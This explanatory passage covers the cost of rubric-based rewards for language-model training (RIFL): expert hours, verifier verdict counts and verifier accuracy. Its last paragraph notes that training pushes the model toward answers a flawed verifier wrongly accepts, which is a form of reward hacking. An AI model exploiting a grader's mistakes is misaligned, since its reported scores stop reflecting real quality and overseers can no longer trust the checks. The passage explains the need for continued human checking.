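Rewards without preference pairs still require experts, who write rubrics instead of comparing answers. RIFL used thousands of expert rubrics and human verdicts for about 19,000 prompts before the main training began. Assessing one answer per prompt would take people about 1,500 hours if each assessment took 4.7 minutes, the time lawyers needed to apply a rubric. That is more than the 1,164 hours estimated earlier for 10,000 comparisons of long answers.

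A rubric for the delivery notice stays useful longer than a preference pair, however, because it applies to any notice a future model writes rather than to two particular answers. It becomes less useful only when the model meets every criterion every time or the shop changes what it wants.

The verifier has to judge many more answers. With groups of 16, one pass through 900 prompts of 19 criteria each requires about 274,000 verdicts. No group of experts could supply them at a reasonable price. A model can, but with F1 scores near 0.73, it is wrong often enough to matter. Training also pushes the model being trained towards answers the verifier wrongly accepts, so people have to keep checking the verifier's verdicts on answers from the latest version of that model.
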